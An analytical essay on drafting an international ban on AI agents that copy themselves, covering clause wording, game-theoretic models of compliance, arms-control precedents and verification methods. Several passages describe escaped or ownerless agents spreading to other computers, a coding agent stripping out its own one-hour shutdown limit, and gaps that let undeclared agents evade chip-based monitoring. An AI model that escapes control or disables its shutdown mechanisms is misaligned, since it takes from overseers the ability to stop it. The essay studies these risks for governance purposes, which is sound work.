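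The obvious weakness is that an agent complies until it does something prohibited, and by then it may be too late. The OECD article therefore proposes that developers prove in advance that their systems will not do anything prohibited, but it says developers of systems based on large language models probably cannot prove this. Taken literally, this standard would turn a ban on self-replicating agents into a ban on nearly all AI agents, which few governments would sign. A fixed test that developers could pass would be more realistic, though some agents would pass it and misbehave later.

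A rule based on behaviour can also catch harmless actions. Plenty of software starts copies of itself for routine reasons, such as handling heavy traffic on a website, so a rule against self-replication still needs some qualification about where the copies go.

### What someone uses it for

The European Union's AI Act contains rules on use, such as its ban on public social scoring. Governments tend to accept such rules more easily because they can keep the technology. The evidence is also familiar to any prosecutor: who gave the instructions, what the instructions said and what happened.

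The cyber item in the *Global Call* is partly a rule on use. The news summary *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance* reports that it would ban the "uncontrolled release" of cyberoffensive agents that disrupt critical infrastructure. This wording might apply to a researcher who published a security tool that somebody else misused, but it does not seem to apply to a state whose closely controlled agent shut down a neighbour's power grid.

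Use is a particularly poor test for agents without a principal. If an agent escapes from a test and breaks into a company's network, nobody is using it. Where there is a user, investigators may have to argue about the user's purpose, because an authorised security test and a real attack can involve the same commands. The 1907 "sole object" rule for sea mines had the same problem.

### Whether a person controls it

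The talks on autonomous weapons have produced the most detailed work on human control. *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, proposes what diplomats call a two-tier approach. The upper tier would ban weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without meaningful human control, as well as weapons that pick out people using data such as heat or weight. The lower tier would allow other autonomous weapons under rules that keep a person in control. Human Rights Watch cites the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty as a model because it bans mines that a victim sets off but permits those that a soldier detonates by remote control.

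On 5 September 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a non-binding text, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Its definition grew out of the expert group's *Rolling text* (2025), which described a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Shortly before the final text was adopted, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had considered and rejected wording about a system's purpose or primary function, according to the United Nations' machine transcript of the session.

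The definition has an exception for targets that people have already chosen. If officers identify a particular formation of tanks and send a weapon to destroy it, the definition doesn't cover the weapon for that attack. If they send the weapon to destroy any tank it finds in a valley, the definition does cover it, because the weapon picks the individual targets. A similar distinction might help with AI agents, since a company could either name the ten servers on which its agent may install software or tell the agent to find suitable servers for itself.

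The two tiers are less settled than the definition. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a July draft that prohibited the use of weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the laws of war require, and criticizes it for not banning weapons that target people. In the last week, the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing, among other things. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine transcript, records his reason: some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that the adopted text dropped references to design and development, and to the predictability and traceability of systems.

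The rest is mostly rules on use. States probably found the broad definition easier to accept because meeting it does not make a weapon illegal. Under a class ban it would, so delegations would have more reason to dispute the wording.

"Human control" can also mean different things. Turkey stated that it should not mean constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia wants each state to decide on the form of control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Participants at the London meeting expected governments and companies to cite national security and claim that superficial oversight was enough. An employee who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day would satisfy a weak requirement for human control. A strict requirement would prohibit every AI agent, including one that sorts invoices, because agents by definition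 act without a person approving each step.

The termination principle is narrower, and it is easier to test because an inspector can ask the operator to stop the agent and see whether it stops. This test would identify an agent that nobody can stop, but it would miss one that does serious damage before anyone thinks of stopping it.

### Whether anyone answers for it

A treaty could instead prohibit running any agent unless a named person or organisation has accepted responsibility for it and can switch it off. Nobody seems to have proposed a class ban in quite these terms. The closest proposal for AI agents is the registry that Blycha and colleagues want, and the draft weapons text of December 2025 also required a "responsible chain of command and control".

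If the treaty banned unregistered agents, a breach would be easy to prove, because an agent either has a valid entry in the register or doesn't. But the ban would catch some harmless agents, such as a student's forgotten project or one that a journalist runs anonymously to avoid a hostile government. It would also miss dangerous agents that were properly registered, and a shell company could register almost any agent in its own name.

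### A clause and five cases

A first draft might borrow from the Beijing statement:

> No party shall build, run or permit an AI agent that can copy itself without human approval.

This looks reasonable until someone applies it.

| Case | Effect of the first draft | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's customer-service agent | May ban it | The underlying model might be able to copy itself if someone gave it the tools |
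| Software that starts extra cloud servers: an agent puts copies of itself on them when a website is busy | Bans it | The firm pays for every server, but no person approves each copy |
| An authorised security test, in which an agent breaks into a client's network and installs copies of itself | Unclear | The client approved the test as a whole |
| A worm, meaning a malicious program that spreads from computer to computer | Allows a traditional one | It has no AI model, so it is not an AI agent, and ordinary criminal law has to deal with it |
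| An agent that copies itself to a stranger's server | Bans it only if nobody approved | A criminal who tells the agent to spread has given human approval |

The failure in the last case is the most serious, and the Beijing wording shares it because it refers to "human approval" without specifying whose. The relevant permission is that of the person entitled to control the computer on which the copy will run. Requiring that permission also solves the cloud and security cases, because the firm has rented its servers and the client has agreed to the test.

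For the customer-service agent, the clause needs a different change. It should apply to an agent based on what it can do as installed, with the tools and passwords it has, rather than what its model might do elsewhere.

"Copy" also needs a definition. A worm could spread only the small program that runs the agent's loop and have each copy call a model that stays on a remote server. The developer could then say that the agent had not copied itself.

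With these changes, and a version of the 1907 rule, the clause might read:

> Each party shall not build or run, and shall prohibit anyone in its jurisdiction from building or running, an AI agent that (a) starts a copy of itself on a computer without the permission of the person entitled to control that computer; or (b) as installed, can start copies of itself, unless the agent and every copy stop within one hour after the operator loses the ability to stop them. A "copy" includes any program that continues the agent's task, even if the model it uses runs elsewhere.

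The ban no longer covers the customer-service agent, provided its tools do not let it start copies of itself. The agent that manages cloud servers is legal if it has a working time limit. The security agent is legal as long as it stays on the machines listed in the client's contract. A copy on any other machine would be evidence of a breach. The clause still does not cover the traditional worm, but it does cover a worm that uses an AI model to plan its next steps. The agent on the stranger's server breaks paragraph (a) regardless of who approved the copying.

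Paragraph (b) covers the case of a hobbyist who gives an agent a cryptocurrency wallet and deletes his own passwords. The agent might rent its servers and never break into anything, so paragraph (a) would not apply because the hosting companies would have given their permission. Since the hobbyist can no longer stop the agent, paragraph (b) requires it to stop by itself.

The time limit could work by having each copy of an agent request a new digital key from the operator every hour and shut down if none arrives. An inspector could test this by cutting the connection and checking that the copy shuts down within the hour. The one-hour limit is somewhat arbitrary. An agent can do a lot of damage in that time, but a limit of a few minutes would shut down useful agents whenever a network failed.

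A more serious difference from 1907 is that an agent that writes code might remove its own time limit, whereas a mine could not rebuild its fuse. A proper test would therefore have to give the agent a chance to remove the limit. The company that supplies the model could enforce the limit from outside by refusing requests from any agent whose key had expired. This would not work if a copy of the agent carried its own model, which is possible with the many models that developers publish for anyone to download.

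The clause also applies to governments. An intelligence service that breaks into foreign computers could no longer use an agent that spreads across them by itself, and some states may want to keep that option.

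## Testing whether states share an interest in the ban

Before accepting the draft clause on self-copying agents, each government would want to know what it would get in return, and different governments might reach different answers. A drafter can estimate those answers before talks begin by comparing what each state gains from having the agents with what it loses when others have them.

### From a list of states to a game

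The test has four steps:

1. List the states that the ban cannot do without. For AI agents, these are probably the states whose companies build the most capable models, the states that host most of the rented computers, and any state that already uses such agents against others. Cleobury (2023), in *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI*, warns that a treaty on military AI would have limited effect if the main users stayed away, however many other countries signed it.
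2. For each of these states, estimate what it gains from having the agents and what it loses when others have them.
3. Use the estimates to rank four outcomes from that state's point of view. By convention, T is its payoff when it cheats and the others keep the ban, R is its payoff when everyone keeps the ban, P is its payoff when there is no ban, and S is its payoff when it keeps the ban and the others cheat.
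4. Find the ranking in the table.

| Ranking | Name of the game | What it means for a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| R > T and S > P | Harmony | The state would give up the agents whatever the others did |
| R > T > P > S | Stag hunt | The state will keep the ban if it believes the others will, so the treaty mainly has to reassure it |
| T > R > P > S | Prisoner's dilemma | The state prefers a ban to no ban but does best by cheating, so the treaty needs detection and a credible response |
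| T > P > R > S | Deadlock | The state prefers no ban, and somebody would have to offer it something else, as Britain's rivals got protection for neutral trade in 1856 |

Two states can face different payoffs from the same agents, and so be in different games. A treaty's design matters most to a state in a prisoner's dilemma, because better detection can change what that state does. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) examines how cooperation depends on the payoffs, the weight states give to the future, and whether they can tell cooperation from cheating. A simple model combines all three.

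### How soon the parties must notice cheating

If two states play the prisoner's dilemma only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If they play repeatedly, each can threaten to abandon the ban once it catches the other cheating. Suppose cheating goes unnoticed for L periods, after which both states abandon the ban permanently. A discount factor, d, measures how much they care about the future. If d is 0.9, a payoff next period is worth 90 per cent of the same payoff now.

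A state that keeps the ban gets R in every period, which is worth

> R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d)

A state that cheats gets T for L periods and P in every period after that, which is worth

> [T(1 − d^L) + P·d^L] / (1 − d)

Restraint holds when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging gives

> d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The numerator is what a state gains in each period of undetected cheating, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls when the other side responds. The left-hand side shrinks as L grows, so slower detection makes the condition harder to meet.

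If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 is about 0.48, the parties must notice cheating within six periods. Keeping the ban is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 if it lasts six periods and 30.9 if it lasts seven.

These numbers are made up, and nobody can measure a government's payoffs this precisely, but changing them shows how the limit depends on a government's patience and its payoff from the ban. With a more patient government, for which d is 0.95, the limit rises from six periods to thirteen. If a state instead gets only 2 from the ban rather than 3, the limit falls from six periods to two.

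Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same kind of condition in continuous time. He finds that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms is more tempted to break them. He also points out that states have no reason to negotiate seriously over a deal they expect to be unenforceable. In his model, patience makes agreements easier to enforce but also makes good terms worth more, so patient states have more reason to hold out for them.

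### Where the model breaks

The threat to abandon the ban works only if the cheater still has something to lose when the other side carries it out. Suppose secret cheating has a probability q of producing a lead so large that the cheater keeps receiving T whatever the other side does. The fraction then becomes (T − R) / [(1 − q)(T − P)]. In the example, a one-in-four chance of such a lead cuts the limit from six periods to three, and a one-in-two chance cuts it to zero.

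Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss a similar problem with American promises not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. States usually hold each other to their word through repeated dealings, but a country with a decisive advantage might no longer care about those dealings. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that AI can provide such an advantage, but rivals might act on the fear of one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause in AI development by the United States and China, concludes that an agreement holds only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance.

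This is probably a bigger problem for a general pause on AI than for a ban on self-copying agents. A state that secretly kept such agents could do a lot of damage with them, but the agents alone seem unlikely to leave a major power unable to respond.

The model also assumes that the injured state responds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, complains that Washington usually avoids confronting violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If that is right, L should run until the response, which may come years after the discovery. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that when one party can quit an AI agreement overnight, the other can also respond overnight, so the first to cheat gains only a small lead.

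Identifying the cheater is harder. In the model, each state eventually learns that the other has cheated, but in practice a government might find a copy of an agent on a ministry server and not know who sent it. If the agent had escaped from a company's test, abandoning the treaty would punish a state that had not cheated. A treaty on agents therefore needs a milder first response, such as demanding an explanation and help in shutting the agent down. With many parties, ending the treaty over one cheater would also punish all the others.

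Even when the condition holds, restraint is possible but not assured. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that mutual racing is also an equilibrium, meaning neither country would gain by stopping alone.

### When states have given up weapons

The payoffs are guesses, so it helps to look at what states have agreed to give up. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, review attempts to control weapons, from ancient prohibitions on poison to modern treaties. They argue that states weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and threats to political stability. In their account, success then depends on whether the line between permitted and prohibited weapons is clear, whether states can comply and check each other's compliance, and how few states have to agree.

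A weapon's military value matters most in whether states will accept a ban on it. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but the states that have them keep them because no other weapon can replace them. Chemical weapons have some value, since they force the enemy to fight in gas masks, but they were never central to military power. Most states gave them up because of the suffering they cause and the fear of retaliation. This fits Lena Trabucco's conclusion, written for the Hoover Institution, that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power.

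Clear lines also help states keep to a ban. Scharre and Lamberth contrast the simple rule against poison gas with attempts before the Second World War to allow submarines and bombers to attack some targets but not others. States abandoned those limits during the war. Fear of reprisal affected whether states complied, but a treaty's legal status seems to have made little difference. Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI would be about as workable as a nineteenth-century promise not to industrialise, though states in that period did ban exploding bullets. A ban on a class of agents would have to be similarly narrow.

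Scharre and Lamberth also advise that early bans should focus on what a weapon is intended to do rather than on technical details that may change. Their example is the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. An inspector can learn something about a laser's intended use from the device itself, so this kind of intent may be easier to check than the motives that caused trouble for the mercenary treaties. The one-hour limit on agents has a similar advantage.

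*Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) identifies six traits that affect whether states accept limits on a weapon. The paper is not about AI agents, so the last column is only a rough application of the traits to them.

| Trait | The historical record | Self-copying agents |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | States rarely give up weapons that win wars or reach protected targets | Hard to ban, since they could reach a great many computers quickly |
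| Novelty | Mixed | Unclear |
| Deployment | States accept bans more easily before they have fielded the weapon, as with blinding lasers | Easier to ban now than later, if few armed forces depend on them |
| Medical compatibility | Bans are easier when doctors cannot treat the wounds by normal means | Mostly irrelevant |
| Disruptiveness | Bans on weapons that upset the existing order, such as the crossbow, have nearly always failed | Hard to ban |
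| Notoriety | Campaigns can turn opinion against even a widely used weapon | Growing since the escapes of July 2026 |

Watts says that effectiveness may be the most important of these. In a follow-up, *Autonomous weapons* (2016), he found that autonomous weapons had traits of both kinds but judged that a widely ratified treaty was unlikely soon, and ten years later there is still none.

Checking compliance with a ban can reduce what a state gains from it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states keep arming, even when a deal would save both sides money, because inspections good enough to prove compliance may also show an enemy where to attack. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspections after the Gulf War, even though it had no weapons programme to hide, because it thought the United States would use the inspectors' findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. In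 the payoff model, a shorter L may therefore come with a lower R.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies and finds a "dead zone" for arms control, made up of technologies whose military versions look like civilian ones and that are used throughout the economy and the armed forces. States failed to reach agreements on almost everything in this zone, including drones and cyber weapons. AI agents in general clearly belong there. A narrow class of agents defined by a visible test might be easier to tell apart from ordinary software, but inspectors would still have to look inside systems that do many other jobs.

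All this evidence comes from a biased sample. If Fearon is right that states do not negotiate seriously over unenforceable deals, many hopeless bans never reached a conference, so the treaties that exist make success look more common than it is.

### The mine ban and the states that left

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty outlaws using, making, storing and transferring anti-personnel mines. It entered into force in 1999 without the United States, Russia or China. Abramson reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) that the United States said it still needed such mines on the Korean peninsula.

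The landmine treaty succeeded early partly because many of its parties were probably not in a prisoner's dilemma. Canada, which led the negotiations, had little use for anti-personnel mines and did not fear anyone else's on its own soil, so it could give them up whatever Russia did. Countries with mines in their fields had even more reason to want a ban. Watts also credits a patient and well-researched public campaign, which made mines notorious even though armies everywhere had them. The treaty was also less absolute than it looked. Scharre and Lamberth note that its drafters put complicated exceptions into the definitions. For example, the ban does not cover mines designed for vehicles.

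The treaty may have influenced some states that never joined. According to Abramson, the United States stopped producing these mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it offered some to Ukraine in 2024.

Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland then left the landmine ban treaty. The Baltic states had joined between 2003 and 2005, and Finland and Poland in 2012. All five border Russia, which invaded Ukraine in 2022. Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025) reports that they cited the increased military danger from Russia. They gave notice between 27 June and 20 August 2025, and each withdrawal took effect six months later. The Baltic states were out by the end of December 2025, and Brussels Signal (2025) gives 10 January 2026 as the date for Finland and 20 February for Poland. The withdrawals reduced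 the number of parties from 166 to 161. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

Ukraine, also a party, tried to suspend the treaty in July 2025. The other parties rejected this because the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a state at war complete its withdrawal. In December the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the geographic limits on American use.

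Russia had never joined the treaty, so the five had always kept a ban that Russia ignored. This was a small disadvantage while an invasion seemed unlikely. They left because the mines looked much more valuable to them after 2022, not because they had caught another party cheating, and no improvement in verification would have made the mines look less valuable. Anyone testing a ban on AI agents should therefore estimate each state's payoffs for the worst year it can plausibly expect, with its most dangerous neighbour outside the treaty.

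*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, draws a different lesson from mines, arguing for rules on use, such as the 1996 protocol on landmines, over an outright ban. The withdrawals lend this some support, since a state that may keep a weapon under restrictions has less reason to leave a treaty. But Russia had accepted the 1996 protocol and still laid mines across large parts of Ukraine.

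A state that left a ban on agents could also return to the banned activity sooner than one that left the ban on mines. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs wrote in *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* that the country could now start planning to bring mines back. A state that had kept its AI models and engineers could probably have a prohibited agent running within days, so six months' notice would protect the other parties less than it did with mines.

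### Agents that serve no state, and agents that only seem to

An ownerless agent follows no one's instructions, so no state gains from letting it run. It could harm any state whose banks and hospitals are online. The United States and China also share an interest in not mistaking an escaped agent's actions for a deliberate attack.

Because prevention costs money, this is a prisoner's dilemma with a small temptation rather than harmony. A government has to supervise its companies, and the companies may have to test their agents more slowly. Each government might prefer to let its own companies move ahead while others took these precautions. If T is 3.2 instead of 5 and the other numbers stay the same, the parties have 22 periods to notice a breach instead of six. States can probably sustain a ban like this even with mediocre verification.

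If a state gains more from passing off its own agents as ownerless than it loses when others do the same, P is greater than R and the game is deadlock. With P at 3.5, the fraction in the model is 2/1.5, or about 1.33. Faster detection won't help, because d^L can never be more than 1 and so can't reach that value.

A state that does not share an interest in the ban may still sign the treaty, because it risks little by signing if nobody can prove a breach. Its current conduct is better evidence of its interests than its signature. A drafter could look at whether it prosecutes hackers who attack foreign targets from its territory, and whether it helps other governments trace them.

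A state that relies on deniable intrusions would dislike paragraph (a) of the draft clause, the rule against copying without permission. Paragraph (b), the one-hour limit, should attract more states, because even an intelligence service presumably wants to be able to stop its own agents. But paragraph (b) alone would leave a serious gap, since deniable attacks would remain legal under the treaty as long as somebody could stop them.

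### Lawbreakers and defenders

Critics of arms control often argue that a ban restrains only the states that obey it. The National Institute for Public Policy mocks commentators who write as if hostile states were willing to limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. Some governments have taken this worry seriously enough to withdraw from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

The objection is strong when a state needs the banned weapon to resist a state that cheats. Finland thinks it needs mines to slow an invading army. It would not defend itself against a runaway agent by releasing one of its own, so it gives up much less by obeying a ban on such agents while others cheat. A ban also affects people who ignore it if they depend on people who obey it. A criminal who rents servers in a country that enforces the ban can lose them. He may move to a country that doesn't, and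 then the objection holds. Scharre and Lamberth observe that most arms control agreements have been violated, but that partly successful ones can still reduce harm.

Another objection is that defenders need the same agents as attackers. Defenders do need agents that find weaknesses and repair them faster than people can. The draft clause allows such agents on any network whose owner agrees. It also lets researchers study dangerous agents on isolated computers that they can switch off.

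The clause would forbid a defensive agent that spreads through strangers' computers to repair them, but there is a good case against such agents anyway. The Welchia worm, released in 2003, removed the Blaster worm and tried to install Microsoft's security update, but it generated so much traffic that it disrupted many of the networks it reached.

The one-hour limit is harder to defend in wartime. An enemy could cut a base off from headquarters and wait an hour for the base's defensive agents to shut down. A military could avoid this by giving someone on the base the power to stop the agents and renew their keys, since the clause requires an operator but does not restrict where the operator is. This would not work on an uncrewed submarine or satellite. Armed forces would probably ask for an exception in those cases, at least for agents that can copy themselves only within the vehicle's own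 computers.

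## Testing whether the ban can be verified

The payoff model assumes that states eventually notice when one of them cheats. Under a ban on self-copying agents, that would mean finding a program that may occupy a few rented servers among millions. Most work on verifying AI agreements concerns larger targets. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, which reports on a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, describes verification as independently confirming, for example, how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested it properly. A ban on agents would also require states to find out where copies are running and whether anyone can stop them.

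### What leaves a trace

An inspector could look for evidence at four stages.

| Stage | What an inspector could observe | What he would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Thousands of specialised chips, their power supply and the buildings that house them | Small changes to a finished model, which need few chips |
| Storing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Security and access logs at the developer's data centre | A copy on a hard drive in somebody's desk |
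| Running the agent | The operator's account with a hosting company or a model provider | An agent that runs a downloaded model on its owner's machine |
| Acting on other people's systems | Break-ins, new files and working copies of the agent | Who launched it |

Training is the easiest stage to detect. A developer runs thousands of AI chips together for months, and the chips constantly exchange results, so it helps to keep them close together. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a draft treaty, Scher (2025) points out that one H100, a common AI chip, uses about as much electricity as an average home. A data centre with 50,000 of them needs as much power as a fair-sized town. Companies also tend to announce where their large data centres are, because they are proud of them. A state could hide a data centre underground or under the sea, but in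 *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that this would take more accomplices, any of whom might reveal it.

Splitting the training among many small sites would make it harder to spot. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers can do this with little loss of efficiency. If they can, inspectors would have to check small data centres too.

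Running an agent takes far less equipment. Someone who downloads a published model can modify it and run it on a small scale for a few thousand dollars, using ordinary consumer hardware. An agent that calls a model over the internet needs even less hardware, because the program that controls its loop can run on a server with no AI chip. Copies of an agent have little need to exchange data, so they can run in different countries.

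The draft clause regulates this nearly invisible stage, not training. Baker and colleagues study only activities that use thousands of AI chips for months, and they acknowledge that a powerful model may not need that scale to be dangerous. But the clause has one advantage over a limit on training, because an agent that copies itself without permission leaves the copy on somebody else's computer, where the owner can find it without asking any government for access.

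### The main mechanisms

Baker and colleagues say a verifier has to confirm four things: that a state's declarations are true, that the declared activities follow the rules, that nothing undeclared is happening at known sites, and that there are no hidden sites. A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever of these checks is weakest.

An inspector can apply the one-hour test to a declared agent fairly easily. Finding agents that nobody declared is much harder.

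A chip registry would record each AI chip's owner and location from manufacture to destruction, and inspectors would check random samples. Scher estimates, speculatively, that about three factories make the main component of nearly all AI chips, so tracking new ones looks feasible. Tracing the millions already in use would be harder. The treaty he and his colleagues drafted would set its threshold at roughly eight H100s, which together cost $200,000 to $300,000, and would exclude gaming chips. Even this low threshold would miss an agent whose loop runs on an ordinary web server.

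Inspectors could start visiting data centres as soon as governments let them in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. Inspectors could also check new buildings for hidden rooms during construction, as nuclear inspectors do. But an inspector can't tell from counting chips or looking at a server whether it is running a prohibited agent.

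Devices built into the chips could give an inspector more information. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, because the delay in its reply limits how far it can be from each server. It can also sign a record of the programs it runs. But the state under inspection owns the chip and may tamper with it. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break the security of a certified Intel component in 2020. If the flaws were in the hardware itself, the chips might have to be replaced, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

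An alternative is to attach separate devices that read the traffic between chips or measure the chips' power use. Harack and colleagues think states might be able to design, build and install such devices in as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because the most thorough versions would require manufacturers to redesign equipment around the chips, and states might need millions of the devices.

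Built-in devices and traffic readers are the most promising technical mechanisms for a ban on agents, because they might reveal even small uses of a powerful model. They could also help keep a model's weights encrypted everywhere except on approved chips, though it is too late to do this for models that developers have already published. A cheaper proposal, which limits how much data can flow between groups of chips, would do nothing about agents, because it is meant to block large training runs while letting people keep using finished models.

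Data centres could also keep records of every job their chips perform. A verifier would re-run random samples in a data centre that both sides trusted, then add up the declared hours to see whether any chips had time for undeclared work. Researchers have not fully solved the problem of fake records designed to pass the sample checks. The totals would also be approximate. If they were accurate to within 1 per cent, a site with 50,000 chips could have 500 unaccounted for, and one server with eight chips can often run a large model for many copies of an agent at once. An agent's work is also difficult to re-run, because each step depends on what a website or another computer sent back at the time. Harack and colleagues call the verification of AI agents an underexplored challenge.

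Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Inspectors would confidentially show employees some of what their employer had declared and meet them regularly in person, so that managers could not easily silence anyone. They might also offer rewards. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and it would be hard to keep that many people quiet. But a prohibited agent might need only one engineer, or a small team inside an intelligence service. There may also be fewer people to interview as AI takes over more engineering work.

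National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the suspect state's cooperation, by recruiting sources, intercepting messages or breaking into computers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations this way. Under a ban on AI agents, intelligence would probably be the best way to learn who launched a copy found on a stranger's server. But an agency may refuse to share its evidence for fear of exposing a source, and governments without strong agencies would have to rely on what others told them. An agency that used self-copying AI agents would also have little reason to draw attention to the technique.

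In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart also thought most verification mechanisms needed years of research, although physical access could often substitute for missing technology. These estimates are for AI chips in data centres. Finding a few undeclared agents on ordinary servers will probably remain infeasible for much longer.

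### How much inspection a state can accept

States might reject even a technology that could find every agent, because inspectors' findings can help an enemy. Coe and Vaynman make this point about Iraq, but it applies to arms control generally.

The verifier needs a minimum amount of transparency to detect cheating in time, and the inspected state can safely allow only a limited amount. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is within that limit. Coe and Vaynman argue that this problem also obstructed arms control among the great powers between the world wars, and between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

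Harack and colleagues add that the conflict between transparency and security is worse when the information is very sensitive and when inspectors learn a lot that has nothing to do with the treaty. The conflict largely disappears if the other side's spies already know everything an inspection would reveal.

How intrusive verification would be depends on what inspectors need to check. An inspector testing a declared agent needs to learn only whether it stops within an hour, and the operator can give it a dummy task for the test. If a copy turns up on a bank's server, the bank already has the evidence, though it may be reluctant to reveal its weak security. Proving that a state has no undeclared agents would be much more intrusive, because inspectors would need to search government, military and company computers that also hold war plans, customer records and trade secrets. Few governments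 would agree to that, and those with the most to hide would probably be the least willing.

Cryptography might help. Harack and colleagues describe a system that works roughly like this:

1. As a data centre operates, its chips or devices in its network compute a short string from each piece of data. The string does not reveal the data, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them.
2. The state gives the strings to the verifier.
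3. The state later supplies the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected. Matching strings confirm that the data are genuine.
4. The verifier's tests run there, and neither side can take out anything except the result, such as a pass or a fail.

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or firms to expose their secrets. This is more plausible for a limited number of large data centres than for every server in a country, because the tools can only check computers that have the verification equipment.

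### Biological and chemical weapons

The biological and chemical weapons conventions both ban weapons based on technology with many peaceful uses, but only the chemical one has inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. According to Harack and colleagues, it has no verification system partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. President Nixon, who had ended the American programme, reportedly said, "We'll never use the damn germs." Inspectors would also have had to collect information about civilian biotechnology, possibly including trade secrets.

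The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the laboratory, but they had no right to inspect it, and the Soviet Union could veto any complaint to the UN Security Council. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

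Whistleblower programmes rely on the difficulty of keeping a large group quiet. Biopreparat is a somewhat discouraging precedent because it kept most of its secrets for about 15 years, though its scientists lived in a closed country and had nobody safe to tell.

States later tried to add inspections. After six years of talks, the United States rejected a draft protocol in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and company secrets. Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict this result.

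The Chemical Weapons Convention took decades to negotiate because states would not agree to it until they had solved the verification problem. It sorts chemicals into lists and sets quantities above which states must declare a factory or open it to inspection. Phosgene, for example, killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A state must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and inspectors can visit plants that make more than 200 tonnes. By 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the stockpiles that parties had declared, over 72,000 tonnes. A party can also demand a challenge inspection of any suspicious site, declared or not, although none appears to have done so.

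Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators concluded that its government used sarin again in 2017. Inspections did not prevent all cheating, but they made it harder because Syria no longer had most of its stockpile.

Chemical inspectors can ignore small quantities because an army needs tonnes of gas. An exemption like this makes much less sense for germs, since a biologist can grow a large amount of anthrax from a small sample. Training a large model is more like making chemical weapons because it takes a lot of specialised equipment, but a self-copying agent is more like a germ, since one copy that inspectors overlook can become thousands. States were also willing to ban biological weapons without verification because they saw little military use for them. They see many uses for AI agents, so they are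 less likely to accept an unverified ban.

### What an alarm would mean

Soviet officials gave an innocent explanation for the deaths in Sverdlovsk, which Yeltsin's government abandoned more than a decade later. When an AI agent attacks, an innocent explanation will often be true. Because an escaped agent can look just like one that a state sent, investigators may detect an attack quickly without learning whether any state broke the ban.

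Suppose a state violates the ban in 5 per cent of periods, and investigators have a 90 per cent chance of finding signs of a violation when there is one. Ownerless agents cause similar signs in 20 per cent of the other periods. Out of 1,000 periods, 50 contain a state violation, and 45 of those set off an alarm. The other 950 contain no state violation, but 190 of them set off an alarm anyway. The chance that an alarm means a state violation is therefore

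> 45 / (45 + 190) ≈ 0.19

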